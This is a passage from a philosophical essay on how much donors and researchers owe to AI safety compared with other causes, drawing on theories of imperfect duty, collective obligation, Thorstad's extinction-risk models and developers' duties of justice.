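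Some opponents of utilitarianism accept that picture. According to the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2011), W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, held that we must do as much good as we can without breaching our other duties. There are two main ways to make such a view less demanding. One is to keep the unlimited duty but add permissions not to fulfil it. The other, which Unruh takes, is to deny that the duty is unlimited.

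She draws on David Wiggins, who thought Ross had misdescribed beneficence. In Wiggins's view, a beneficent person helps this person, rescues that one or promotes some cause because each matters to her in its own way, not because she is trying to increase the total good in the world. What she must do for others depends on her history, who she and they are, and goals she has already taken up, such as education or music.

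On Unruh's view, the duty of beneficence requires a donor to help others often enough, and giving to the hospital is one way to do so. She isn't using an exemption from a duty to do the most good, because she has no such duty. It is therefore a mistake to ask whether her prerogative is strong enough to outweigh the good she could do through AI safety, even when the better option would require little more sacrifice from her.

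Unruh can accept that the far future gives us reasons to act by treating the good that AI safety work might do as a *justifying* reason, one that makes it sensible to give without making it wrong not to. She adds that the strength of such reasons plausibly depends on our commitments and relationships as well as, or instead of, the number of people affected. She also considers a weaker reading of the argument, on which helping the far future is better but not required. She replies that if sacrifices for present and future people both go beyond duty, it is unclear what difference the higher stakes make. Saving resources for the future then becomes "one of many ways in which we can discharge our imperfect duty of beneficence."

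Unruh's view is close to the Kantian defence of latitude, but it doesn't depend on Kant's account of ends. It applies to researchers as well as donors. A researcher who already does enough for others in some other way still does enough, however many people might live in a million years.

### Chappell's answer

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends the stakes-sensitivity principle, replies with a variation on Singer's pond. Someone is drowning, and your finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to save her. You would lose nothing by pressing it. You take your finger away, explaining that saving her would do nothing for music, the cause you have chosen to promote. Chappell thinks no decent person could do this. If he is right, everyone's interests give us at least some reason to help, whatever our own commitments are.

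The case is a problem for Unruh if her view allows you to refuse because you have helped often enough elsewhere. Refusing seems wrong, not merely less good than pressing the button. She could answer, as Hill does, that rescue falls under a separate, stricter duty. That would explain the case without a general duty to do what is best. But the answer is less convincing if the button only spares a stranger a week of pain, because refusing would still be callous even though no one's life is in danger.

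Chappell then adds a second button, which would support the arts, and you can use only one of the two. Some people may think you are free to choose the arts and let the person drown. But if the original button would instead prevent a genocide, Chappell says it would be indecent not to press it. Chappell concludes that permission to favour one's own causes weakens as the stakes rise.

This is his strongest argument against Unruh, because both buttons do some good and pressing either requires no sacrifice. If beneficence left us free to choose among causes, you could choose the arts over preventing the genocide. To defend her view, Unruh has to deny that preventing the genocide is required, treat it as another case of rescue, or accept that very high stakes can limit which causes we may choose. The last option seems the most natural, and it concedes a version of the stakes-sensitivity principle.

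It doesn't follow that the donor must choose AI safety over the hospital. The button is sure to prevent the genocide, but her $5,000 has a one-in-twenty-billion chance of averting a catastrophe. In a closer comparison, one button would have that same chance of averting a catastrophe and the other would be certain to save a single patient. Most people would probably hesitate, and many would save the patient. So the genocide case supports the principle that high stakes matter, but it doesn't show whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit counts as high stakes.

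Chappell also denies that trying to do the most good means caring about an abstract total. Someone who cares about each person separately, and gives everyone's interests their due weight when they conflict, will prefer the outcome that is best overall. That seems right, and it greatly weakens Wiggins's contrast between helping people and increasing the quantity of good. Unruh can still hold that caring about everyone in this way is admirable but not obligatory.

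Chappell's remaining argument is that philosophers pay too much attention to duty. A good person wants to act well, not just do the minimum that duty requires, so when she decides where to give, she asks which option is most worth choosing. If "ought" refers to what is most worth choosing, Chappell finds the stakes-sensitivity principle indisputable. He therefore rejects Unruh's suggestion that the higher stakes might make no difference once we set duty aside, because they still affect which option is better.

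Chappell is right about that, and a donor who wants to know where her money will do the most good should care about it. But Unruh claimed that the donor has no *duty* to choose the best option. On Unruh's account, a donor who agrees with Chappell that AI safety is the better choice does nothing wrong if she gives to the hospital anyway.

### Mogensen on the usual limits

Long before this dispute, philosophers had proposed several ways to limit the demands of beneficence, mainly while asking how much the affluent owe to the poor of their own time. Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, argues that most of these proposals fail once we take future people into account. If at least a billion people live on Earth at any moment for the next billion years, there will be ten quadrillion future lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would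 then be worth as much as saving a hundred million people.

The argument doesn't depend entirely on the view that it is good to create more happy people. Tay-Sachs disease, for example, causes some children to suffer terribly and die young. Mogensen calculates that at its present rate in the United States, one in 320,000 births, it would affect more than thirty billion future children. Someone who cares only about preventing bad lives therefore has very strong reasons to care about the far future too. AI could matter to her for the same reason, because AI systems with bad values might influence human affairs indefinitely, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley point out.

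One popular way to limit beneficence is to let each person give her own interests more weight than other people's. A donor who gives hers a thousand times as much weight can refuse many requests from the poor. But according to Southan's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper, she would have to give her own life a hundred million times the weight of a future person's to favour herself over the far future. A preference that large seems hard to justify.

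A second proposal is that we owe only our fair share, meaning what we would have to do if everyone did their part. This usually makes morality less demanding, because nobody has to make up for people who do nothing. Mogensen argues that it can have the opposite effect here. "Everyone" includes future generations, and if they all did their part, humanity would be more likely to survive and flourish. The future would then be worth more, which would make our efforts to protect it more valuable too. It is less obvious that this would also increase each person's share, since protecting a more valuable future might not require more resources.

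Some philosophers defend utilitarianism by saying that it is demanding only because the world is in such a bad state, and that it would require little of us in a just and prosperous one. But people in a just world could still work to make its future longer and better, so utilitarianism would remain demanding. Others defend a demanding morality on the grounds that requiring less of the rich leaves heavier burdens on the poor. Mogensen argues that this defence also fails, because a utilitarian who attends to the far future would neglect the present poor as well.

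Economists have faced the same problem when asking how much each generation should save for later ones. Southan reports that when their models give future people's welfare full weight, the required saving rate ranges from 50 to 97.5 per cent of income.

Mogensen's arguments are strongest against people who accept a general duty to do good and then try to soften it. They don't apply to Unruh in the same way, because she never accepts that duty. They also don't rule out a cap on sacrifice, beyond which duty demands nothing more, however much good remains to be done. But such a cap doesn't give the donor a reason to choose the hospital over AI safety, since either gift costs her $5,000.

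### Whether the future is worth that much

All these arguments assume that the future is extremely valuable. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, tests this assumption in *High risk, low reward*. Many people who want to reduce existential risk also think it is very high now, perhaps 20 per cent this century. If the risk stays high, humanity probably won't last long, so there is less future to save, even though high risk seems to make their work more urgent.

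His simplest model uses only two numbers. Each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and in each century there is a risk *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the expected value of all the centuries gives

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the series is 0.8*v* + 0.64*v* + 0.512*v* and so on, which adds up to 4*v*. Humanity's whole future is then worth only four times as much as one century. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999 times as much.

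Now suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* but can't change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth *v*, and a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together come to *v*/*r*. The benefit is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. The risk cancels out, so halving a risk of 20 per cent is worth as much as halving a risk of 2 per cent.

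If *r* is 0.2, cutting this century's risk by a tenth lowers it from 20 to 18 per cent. This raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 4.1*v*, a gain of a tenth of a century's value. Removing this century's risk entirely would add only one century's value.

These results change the donor's calculation. Suppose again that a century is worth ten billion lives and that her $5,000 cuts the risk by one in twenty billion. With a constant risk of 20 per cent, surviving this century is worth 5*v*, or fifty billion lives, so her gift is worth about two and a half lives, only slightly more than the one or two she could save through global health. The estimate of what her money achieves was meant to be cautious, and if AI safety work were a hundred times as effective, her gift would be worth 250 lives. But her case for AI safety would then depend on how well the work reduces risk rather than on the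 vast number of people who might live in the future.

Thorstad tries several changes that might support the larger figure. At 20 per cent risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v* if the value of each century grows in proportion to time, and 4.5*v* if it grows with the square of time. If centuries don't grow in value, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century forever would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

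It makes much more difference if the risk later falls. Carl Sagan suggested that new technologies have brought humanity into a "time of perils", which it may survive by learning to control them. Thorstad supposes that the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops to a lower level *s* for good. The future after the drop is worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*, and cutting this century's risk by *f* is worth

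*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *fv*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The first part is the benefit during the dangerous period and is never more than *fv*. The second part is the better chance of reaching the safe period, and it can be very large. With a present risk of 20 per cent, Thorstad's figures for cutting this century's risk by a tenth are:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
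|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

If the danger lasts two centuries, the donor's gift is worth about 4,000 lives if the risk then falls to 0.01 per cent, but only about forty if it falls to 1 per cent. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the gift is again worth two and a half lives.

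Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long, happy life will follow, it makes sense for her to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the days she has.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall as quickly as the argument requires. People who think it is high now usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail in either about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Greater unity among nations, for example, might make governments care about everyone's survival, not just their own citizens'. But some countries contain more than 5 per cent of the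 world's people, so unity would make survival at most twenty times as important to their governments.

He sets aside the possibility that matters most for AI safety, that AI itself might end the time of perils. Advanced AI might, for instance, put civilisation under the control of a single body that could manage the other risks. Someone who expects AI either to destroy humanity soon or to make it secure for a very long time is assuming a short period of danger followed by a very low risk. On that assumption, the stakes are as high as Greaves and MacAskill's argument requires. But the assumption includes long-term security as well as danger, and evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't show that surviving it would make humanity safe.

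But the donor doesn't have to be sure of it. If she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her gift is worth 4,000 lives, that chance alone adds forty lives to its expected value, which is still far more than she could achieve through global health. Thorstad's model therefore lowers the stakes decisively only for someone who is very confident that the risk will stay high. For everyone else, the case for AI safety depends largely on the chance of a long and safe future, multiplied by the one in twenty billion chance that the donor's money makes the difference.

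## The view that the duty belongs to a group

The donor's one in twenty billion chance of averting a catastrophe looks so small partly because it is calculated from her money alone. Reducing the danger from AI takes many people, so some philosophers would ask what they all owe together before asking what she owes.

Jonathan Cohen, whose work Schroeder discusses, imagines twenty people on a desert island. Ten have plenty of food and ten have very little. Eight of the rich islanders each feed one poor islander, the other two give nothing, and two poor islanders stay close to starvation. Cohen says that if the two hungry islanders blame anyone, they should blame the two who gave nothing, even if the other eight still have food to spare. He concludes that each person owes only her fair share, however little the others do.

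Liam Murphy reaches much the same conclusion by treating beneficence as a principle addressed to people as a group. This raises the questions of how to divide the work and what each person owes when others shirk. Cohen divides the work by what is fair, while Murphy divides it in whatever way does the most good. For shirking, Murphy proposes a "Compliance Condition", under which the demands of beneficence on a person must not increase as she expects other people to do less. She therefore never owes more than she would if everyone complied from now on.

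The donor's fair share of AI safety work might be very small. The $409 million that Coefficient Giving granted in 2025 comes to about $1.20 for each person in the United States. If adequate safety work cost fifty times as much, and Americans alone split the bill equally, she would owe about $60. She could then give the other $4,940 to the hospital, or keep it. Singer's objection to the donor who offers £5 was that other people won't give. Cohen and Murphy agree that others won't give, but deny that this changes what a donor owes.

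### Two children in the pond

Megan and Nick are walking past a shallow pond in which two children are drowning. Megan wades in and saves one, but Nick keeps walking. If they had both done their part, each would have saved one child, so on Cohen's and Murphy's views Megan has done her share and may leave the second child to drown.

Schroeder, who takes the case from James Rachels, reports that Cohen and Murphy both accept this result but seem to wish they could avoid it. They think any change that required Megan to go back would also require her to make up for everyone who gives nothing to the poor. Even more strangely, Murphy's view implies that anyone who would be better off in a world where everybody behaved morally has no duty of beneficence in this one, not even to throw a life preserver to a drowning child.

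Fair shares settle the eight generous islanders' real complaint that they shouldn't have to do the other two's part as well. But that complaint is between the rich islanders. The second child in the pond has no reason to care whether saving her is unfair to Megan, and the people an AI catastrophe would kill have no reason to care whether saving them is unfair to donors. Because most people give nothing to AI safety, the donor is always in Megan's position.

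### Three tests for an imperfect duty

Schroeder thinks Cohen and Murphy were right to start with the group but wrong about how its duty reaches the members. His alternative is meant to pass three tests that he thinks every theory of imperfect duty must meet:

- *Specification.* The theory must state exactly what the duty requires. An act is either required or it isn't, just as a proposition can't be a little bit necessary.
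- *Latitude.* The duty to send money to Oxfam must turn out less onerous than the duty to save a drowning child, and leave the giver some discretion.
- *Imperfection.* The theory must say what sets imperfect duties apart, in a way that explains why people can often do more than these duties require, and why doing more usually has moral value. A person can be more generous than she has to be. She can't repay more than she owes, because any extra money she hands the lender is a gift.

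Grotius and Pufendorf defined imperfect duties as those that nobody may be forced to perform, and Mill as those that nobody has a right to have performed. A duty to give $1,000 to Oxfam could meet both definitions and still leave the donor no choice about how much to give or to whom. These theories therefore fail the test of latitude.

A theory could instead leave the amount open. Schroeder then asks of each sum whether a donor may give less. If she always may, there is no amount she must give, and so no duty. If there are sums she may not go below, the highest of them is what she owes, and she is not free to choose the amount. This argument may be too quick. No exact height separates tall people from the rest, yet some people are clearly tall. Similarly, a donor who gives $1 might clearly fail in her duty, and one who gives $5,000 clearly fulfill it, without any exact sum at which failure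 turns into success. Schroeder's argument works only if requirements, unlike tallness, cannot be vague.

The most popular theories treat an imperfect duty as a duty to choose from a list of acts. For example, a donor must give $1,000 to Oxfam, $2,000 to the Red Cross, or fifty hours to a food bank. Such a duty is precise and still leaves her a choice. But as Michael Stocker pointed out in 1967, this account would make every duty imperfect, since even a borrower can choose how to repay. He tried to repair the theory by counting only the options that matter morally, but admitted that this led to other problems.

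Kantians say the duty is to adopt an end or a principle. Schroeder prefers this to the other theories, partly because even someone with nothing to give can fulfil such a duty. But he objects that the principle would have to require us to act every time we pass a drowning child but only sometimes when Oxfam writes to us, and explaining that difference was the original problem. Sticker later tries to explain it with his argument about distress, though as we saw, that argument doesn't settle the case of donations to distant people.

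A duty held by a group easily passes two of the tests. It can be precise, as "Feed all the poor" is. A member who does more than her part is doing someone else's duty for them, which explains why doing more is possible and good. The view must still explain latitude without allowing Megan to walk away from the second child.

### How a missing plan leaves room for choice

Alice, Bob and Carol play in a piano trio and rehearse at David's house. In return, the trio agrees to paint it. Alice falls ill, and David comes home to a house that is two-thirds painted. David would not be satisfied if Bob and Carol told him that they had each done a third and he should complain to Alice. The trio owes him a painted house, and its members can decide how to divide the work.

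So a group's duty can be more than the sum of its members' shares. But if each member had to do whatever the rest left undone, the donor would again have to give until she had nothing to spare, as in Singer's view. Schroeder's answer to this problem depends on how groups make decisions.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Three directors agree that their company will go bankrupt unless it cuts costs. One wants to lay off workers, another to reduce benefits and the third to defer pay. Each proposal fails two to one, so the board has rejected every option while agreeing that it must take one. Pettit and Christian List proved that no method of combining individual opinions can avoid such contradictions in every case while meeting certain plausible conditions. The directors have to resolve theirs together, for example by debating the options and voting again. Until they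 do, the company has no plan, so nobody can work out what it will do by examining what each director thinks.

Anyone with a duty needs a plan for fulfilling it and a back-up in case it fails. For example, a borrower who finds the road to the bank closed must look for another road. A group also needs a back-up for when some of its members don't do their part. A member's duty therefore depends on the state of the group's plans, and Schroeder distinguishes three cases.

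A well-organised society has reasonable plans and back-ups, and each member must do her part in them. Her part could be large, but such a society would probably spread the cost widely, for instance through progressive taxes.

A disorganised society has bad plans. They may be useless, like telling Megan to save the child by praying to water spirits, or unfair, as when a large majority votes to make a small middle-class minority pay for the whole police force. Schroeder thinks members should generally ignore such plans, though he admits that people may sometimes have to obey unjust or pointless laws.

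An unorganised society has no plan for what to do when people fail to comply, and Schroeder thinks ours is mostly like this. The lack of a plan makes no difference in the pond case, because Nick has gone, there is little time, and the only reasonable back-up is for Megan to save the second child, so she must do it. World hunger has many reasonable back-ups. A society could offer incentives to people who give nothing, tax them, or ask those who already give to give more. Ours hasn't chosen one, so there is no fact about which applies, and Megan doesn't have to give away every spare dollar.

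This freedom has a lower limit, because Megan already owes at least what every reasonable plan would require of her. Schroeder suspects that any reasonable plan for ending hunger would require most people in rich countries to give far more than they do. Even after Megan has given that much, her conscience is not wholly clear, because she belongs to a group that is failing in its duty while the hungry go unfed. She must take steps to get the group organised, such as voting, lobbying and protesting.

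The account handles the two children very well, and its explanation of latitude is unusual. Herman thinks helpers need discretion because it is part of what makes help valuable. Schroeder thinks people have discretion when their society hasn't done its job, and that they would have less of it in a better-run society.

### Which group, and which plan

To apply this view to AI safety, we need to know which group has the duty. Humanity is one candidate, since everyone would benefit, but Schroeder warns that if other people's need is enough to create a duty, individuals have that duty too, and the group's duty is merely added to theirs. His account works better where a group has caused a harm, failed to prevent it or agreed to deal with it. He cites treaties on rescue at sea as an example of agreement, and climate change as an example of causing harm, where one person's emissions are negligible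 but her country's are not. By the same reasoning, the best candidates for AI are the companies that build dangerous systems and the states that allow them to. The donor and the researcher would be connected to the duty as citizens of those states.

We also need to know exactly what the group must achieve. Feeding all the poor has a natural stopping point, but nobody can remove every risk from AI. A state would have to choose a standard, such as an acceptable yearly chance of catastrophe, and reasonable people would choose different ones. So even for a group, the duty concerning AI is less precise than the duty to feed the poor, which counts against it by Schroeder's own test of specification.

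Even if the group's duty were precise, a donor would not know her part in it. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, compares this to learning that the guests at a birthday party are together entitled to the whole cake, but not how much each guest gets. Dividing a duty, like dividing a benefit, takes a further principle of distribution, and the parts may differ. If a student society has to organise a protest, one member may have to get the permits and another to paint the banner. A plan for AI safety would likewise need money from some people, research from others and legislation from a few.

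No such plan exists, so the donor owes only what every reasonable plan would require of her, which is probably very little. One reasonable plan would make AI companies pay for all of the work and her nothing. Another would use general taxation and cost her perhaps $60. AI safety work costs so much less than ending poverty that governments could fund it without large sacrifices from anyone, so Schroeder's suspicion about hunger doesn't apply to it.

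The researcher's position differs because skill, unlike money, is not interchangeable. Every reasonable plan would need machine-learning researchers, but not him in particular, and would most likely involve recruiting them with good salaries. So he doesn't owe two years now. If hardly anyone else could do the work and nobody else was willing, every reasonable plan might include him, and he would then be in Megan's position.

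A lack of time could have the same effect. Schroeder thinks Megan should go back into the water because the other options have run out. If an AI catastrophe were close and governments could not act soon enough, the only reasonable plan left might be that everyone who can help starts at once. The donor would then owe much more than $60. Someone who expects to have decades to act can reasonably wait for a tax.

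The donor and the researcher both now owe help in getting their society organised. The donor could give to a group that campaigns for public funding of safety research, and the researcher could spend some evenings advising legislators. So the account gives them a reason to favour policy work over technical research, but a much weaker reason to favour AI safety over other causes. Their society is also failing to organise itself against hunger and climate change, and nobody has time to work on every such failure. Unless something else determines which failure they should address first, they can choose, so they still have a version of the freedom over causes that Hill defends.

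### Whether a crowd can have a duty

Schroeder assumes that groups can have duties beyond those of their members. Dietz (2019) explains in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* that Holly Lawford-Smith denies this for groups that aren't organised. Lawford-Smith argues that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, and that only an agent, something able to make decisions and carry them out, can do anything in the relevant sense. A company or a state is an agent, but "humanity" isn't, because it has no way of deciding. In *Duties and Poverty*, Collins also assumes that only agents can have duties, and excludes "the wealthy" and "the international community" as well.

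Philosophers on the other side give the example of strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another. None of them could stop the attacker alone, but several could easily do it together, and it seems natural to say that they should. The example is a weak guide to AI safety, though, because everyone in the car can see what has to be done, and it hardly matters who does which part. People who want to reduce the danger from AI disagree about what would reduce it, and the necessary jobs are specialised.

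If Lawford-Smith is right, Schroeder's account has a problem with unorganised societies, which are the ones he needs it to cover because they leave their members latitude. The objection is weaker if the group is a state, because a state without a plan for AI safety still has a legislature that could adopt one, and in that sense it can act. The objection is much stronger against a duty held by humanity.

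It would also be odd if people could avoid a duty by never organising. The natural answer is that each person has her own duty to help create a group that can act, because of the good such a group could do. In practice, this duty requires the same actions from the donor as Schroeder's view does. But she can't say that "we" have failed to make AI safe, only that she and many others have failed to organise.

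### Doing the most good together

Dietz's own target is effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with money or time. Critics say its members neglect political reform. Brian Berkey had replied that effective altruism already recommends giving to a reform if the donor's money would help bring it about. If the money wouldn't help because too few others will join in, he argued, it is unreasonable to ask her to waste it.

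Dietz thinks this misses something, and he illustrates it with an example of two donors. Each can lift one person out of poverty by giving to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people. Or each can give to a campaign for freer immigration, which will succeed only if both support it.

| | Other donor gives to GiveDirectly | Other donor gives to the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **You give to GiveDirectly** | Two people escape poverty | One person escapes poverty |
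| **You give to the campaign** | One person escapes poverty | Millions escape poverty |

If two donors both give to GiveDirectly, neither could have done better given what the other did, yet together they have left millions in poverty. Dietz infers that they have a duty, as a pair, to do the most good they can. He thinks effective altruists' view is incomplete, though not wrong about what each individual should do. When a group achieves the best result open to it, each member has also done the best she could, so the group's duty never conflicts with its members' individual duties.

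AI safety donors could easily face the same choice. Each might pay for a little research on her own, even though together they could win a law that funds far more. It is hard to know whether they do face this choice. Dietz concedes the same difficulty about politics in general, noting that Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election although her campaign outspent Donald Trump's by about $370 million.

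His account also avoids much of Lawford-Smith's objection. Effective altruist organisations are clearly agents, and he thinks the wider community may be organised enough to count as one, since its members share values and often work together. The large AI safety funders could count as agents for the same reason.

But suppose each donor expects the other to choose GiveDirectly. If the duty belongs only to the pair, neither donor is required to do anything different. Dietz suggests that they use "team reasoning", in which a person asks what we should do and then does her part. He allows team reasoners to be cautious and do their part only if they expect the others to do theirs. That caution is sensible, but two cautious donors who each expect the other to choose GiveDirectly will both keep giving to it unless they talk to each other first.

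Berkey (2019), in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, replies that Dietz has changed the critics' complaint. The critics wanted to show that effective altruists are wrong about what individuals should do, which Dietz doesn't claim. Berkey also denies that effective altruism is incomplete, because as a social movement it already requires its members to be ready to cooperate and pool resources with others who want to do the most good. Donald Regan and Robert Goodin have explained such a requirement in terms of individual duties, so the movement needn't decide whether groups have duties as well.

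Berkey seems right that a readiness to cooperate would solve the case of the two donors. Each would ask the other what she planned to do, and they would agree to support the campaign. If individuals have a duty to be ready to cooperate, the group's duty is less important in practice, but the individual's duty is more demanding than "do the most good you can, given what others do". A donor who picks the best available AI safety charity every December but never looks for people to act with would not fulfil it.

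### Turning the duty into a definite one

A group that agrees on who does what can replace its members' imperfect duties with perfect ones. Buchanan (1996), in *Perfecting Imperfect Duties*, recommends such agreements to businesses, which often accept that they should contribute to some social goal without knowing how much. He claims that joint arrangements have five benefits.

Collective arrangements reduce the temptation to be lax, since a company that owes a fixed sum by a fixed date can't keep putting it off. They are also more efficient, because uncoordinated helpers duplicate some work and leave other work undone. They bring economies of scale and can reach the minimum that some projects need before they achieve anything. They reassure companies that would pay if they could trust their competitors to do the same. Buchanan also expects people to contribute more when they see that everyone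 is doing their fair share.

For this last claim he cites a study by W. Chan Kim and Renée Mauborgne, which found that subsidiaries of multinational firms comply more readily with a global strategy when they think the people who made it treated them fairly. The finding is only weak evidence about rival AI companies, because they don't have a common owner who can replace their managers, as subsidiaries do.

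A pledge is the simplest arrangement. Members of the organisation Giving What We Can promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. This fixes the amount, and it makes laxity harder because a member who skips a year breaks her word. It doesn't fix the cause, so a pledger may never give anything to AI safety. Nor does an ordinary pledge give much assurance. A conditional one would do better. The donor could promise $5,000 a year to a safety fund on condition that a thousand other people promise the same, and the fund would then start with $5 million or not at all. But no pledge reaches people who refuse to sign, and those who do sign choose their own share. (A pledge by the founder of an AI company raises the further question of whether he owed the money already.)

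If Schroeder is right that people must help their society organise, the donor may have some duty to join a reasonable scheme of this kind when one exists. She wouldn't have to join any particular scheme, but it would be hard to justify turning them all down while doing nothing else to get people organised.

Taxation makes the duty definite by fixing how much is owed, when and to whom. The state can also enforce it, as Grotius allowed once a law had added the right. Because taxation reaches people who would never volunteer, each taxpayer can be fairly sure that the others are paying, but taxpayers no longer choose the cause, except as voters. Since a safer world is a collective good, a country that taxes itself to pay for safety research also benefits every country that doesn't. Governments therefore still face the assurance problem that taxation solves among citizens.

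An industry levy would put the cost on developers. Each might pay, say, one per cent of what it spends on training its models into a fund for independent research. Buchanan warns that even if every firm in an industry pays, investors may move their money to industries with no such burden. He doubts that a scheme covering the whole economy, whether voluntary or imposed by governments, is usually worth the trouble. He would rather take the risk of losing investment into account when deciding how much an industry should bear. A national levy on AI developers has the further problem that their foreign competitors wouldn't pay it. Still, a levy would provide more assurance than pledges do and leave the donor with little or nothing to pay.

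### The Alignment Project

The best existing example of a joint arrangement is the Alignment Project, a fund launched in July 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The fund pays for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund started with over £15 million and grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The backers listed on the institute's page *The Alignment Project* include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and private funders such as Schmidt Sciences. Even so, the fund's total is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving granted for AI safety in 2025.

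The fund provides some of the efficiency and scale that Buchanan describes. The institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60 projects, so researchers didn't have to approach each backer separately. Amazon Web Services supplies computing power for experimental work that most universities couldn't afford. But the backers haven't fully combined their judgement, because under the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder may score applications by its own criteria. Business Today reports that OpenAI has said its money doesn't influence the selection.

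The institute's terms for grantees are quite definite. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute pays them monthly in arrears, after grantees report on agreed milestones. It pays in advance only in exceptional cases. Applicants need the backing of a university, non-profit or company, so if our researcher resigned to apply, he would have to find one willing to take him on and cover his costs until the money arrived.

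Almost nothing about what the backers owe is definite. When the fund opened, the UK government invited governments, philanthropists and companies to contribute grants, computing or venture funding, but it didn't assign anyone a share. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, but no rule makes that its fair share or obliges a competitor to match it. The published list of backers doesn't include Google or Meta. Six new partners joined after the launch, as Buchanan would predict if contributors encourage one another, but they may have joined because interest in AI safety was growing anyway.

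In Schroeder's terms, the project is a group activity without a back-up plan. The UK AI Security Institute said when it announced the first grants that applications for another round would open in the summer. It later wrote on its website that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it still expected to run other academic grants. Under a tax or levy, each backer would have owed a definite sum for the next round, even if it wanted to spend the money on something else that year.

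## The view that those who build AI or profit from it owe more than aid

Asking whether £5.6 million was OpenAI's fair share of the Alignment Project treats OpenAI as one helper among many, but OpenAI also builds the kind of system that the research aims to make safe. If a chemical plant leaks solvent into a river, its owners owe the clean-up to the people downstream. They don't earn thanks for it as they would for a donation, and they aren't free to support another cause instead.

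So far we have assumed that neither the donor nor the researcher helped create the danger from AI. On the view considered here, people who put others at risk without their consent, or who gain from the risk, owe protection or repair as a matter of justice. In a well-known argument of this kind, the philosopher Thomas Pogge holds that citizens of rich countries harm the world's poor through global rules that their governments impose, rather than merely failing to help them. A duty of justice is perfect in Mill's sense, because other people have a right to what it requires, and in Grotius's sense, because a court may enforce it.

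On this view, those who build AI or profit from it have much less latitude than a donor. She may give her $5,000 to the hospital because she owes the money to nobody in particular. Someone who has endangered people can't meet his obligation to them by giving to a hospital, any more than a borrower can repay the bank by giving to Oxfam. An AI company can't leave the danger as it is and do good elsewhere, but it may still have some choice about how to meet its obligation. It could reduce the danger by slowing down, testing its models for longer or paying for outside research, and nobody has worked out what it owes for a given chance of catastrophe.

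### Risk without consent

A right never to be put at risk would be absurd, because every driver puts pedestrians at risk. We allow driving because the danger to each pedestrian is small, drivers take care and carry insurance, and nearly everyone benefits from the roads. By their own account, AI companies have trouble meeting these conditions. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has said its AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to eight billion people. No insurer could cover eight billion deaths, and no one would be alive to receive a payout.

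Whoever creates such a risk therefore has to meet their obligation beforehand, by making the disaster less likely. So the argument from justice supports AI safety work in particular, whereas a general duty to help others lets people choose which cause to support.

British courts have held since 1932 that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone they should foresee their acts will closely affect. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) draws on this idea to explain what developers owe to the users of AI agents. The idea seems to apply more strongly to people who don't use the product, since users have at least agreed to use it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the human right to life that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. On this account, designers who go ahead despite a grave risk bear a heightened responsibility,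 but governments must also restrain them.

### Cause, profit, profession and skill

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who held developers of general-purpose AI and governing bodies primarily responsible for most AI risks. The survey defined responsibility by how far someone should lead the response, what skills and resources they have, and how much of the harm they cause. *Unmitigated?* (2026) finds no apparent relationship between how responsible these experts thought companies were for a risk and whether the world's largest companies acknowledged it.

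Someone who causes a danger owes something different from someone who can help with it, and causing it is the clearest basis for an obligation. This applies to companies that train the most powerful models and, to a lesser degree, to researchers who make such models more capable. How much each person owes presumably depends on how much say they have. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, count as "technologists" everyone with authority over a technology's design, development, funding, management or deployment. That includes investors, but probably not a junior engineer who only follows instructions.

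The debt extends to founders, employees with shares and investors who profit from AI, including people who have never trained a model. If your brother steals a painting and gives it to you, you have to return it even though you did nothing wrong. But most of an AI company's revenue is payment for products that customers want, so it is like the stolen painting only if the company wrongs people by endangering them. If it does, shareholders should probably give up what they gained from that wrong, and no more. Suppose $500 of the donor's $5,000 came from selling AI shares. She might owe up to $500 to AI safety on this ground, and would keep her latitude over the other $4,500.

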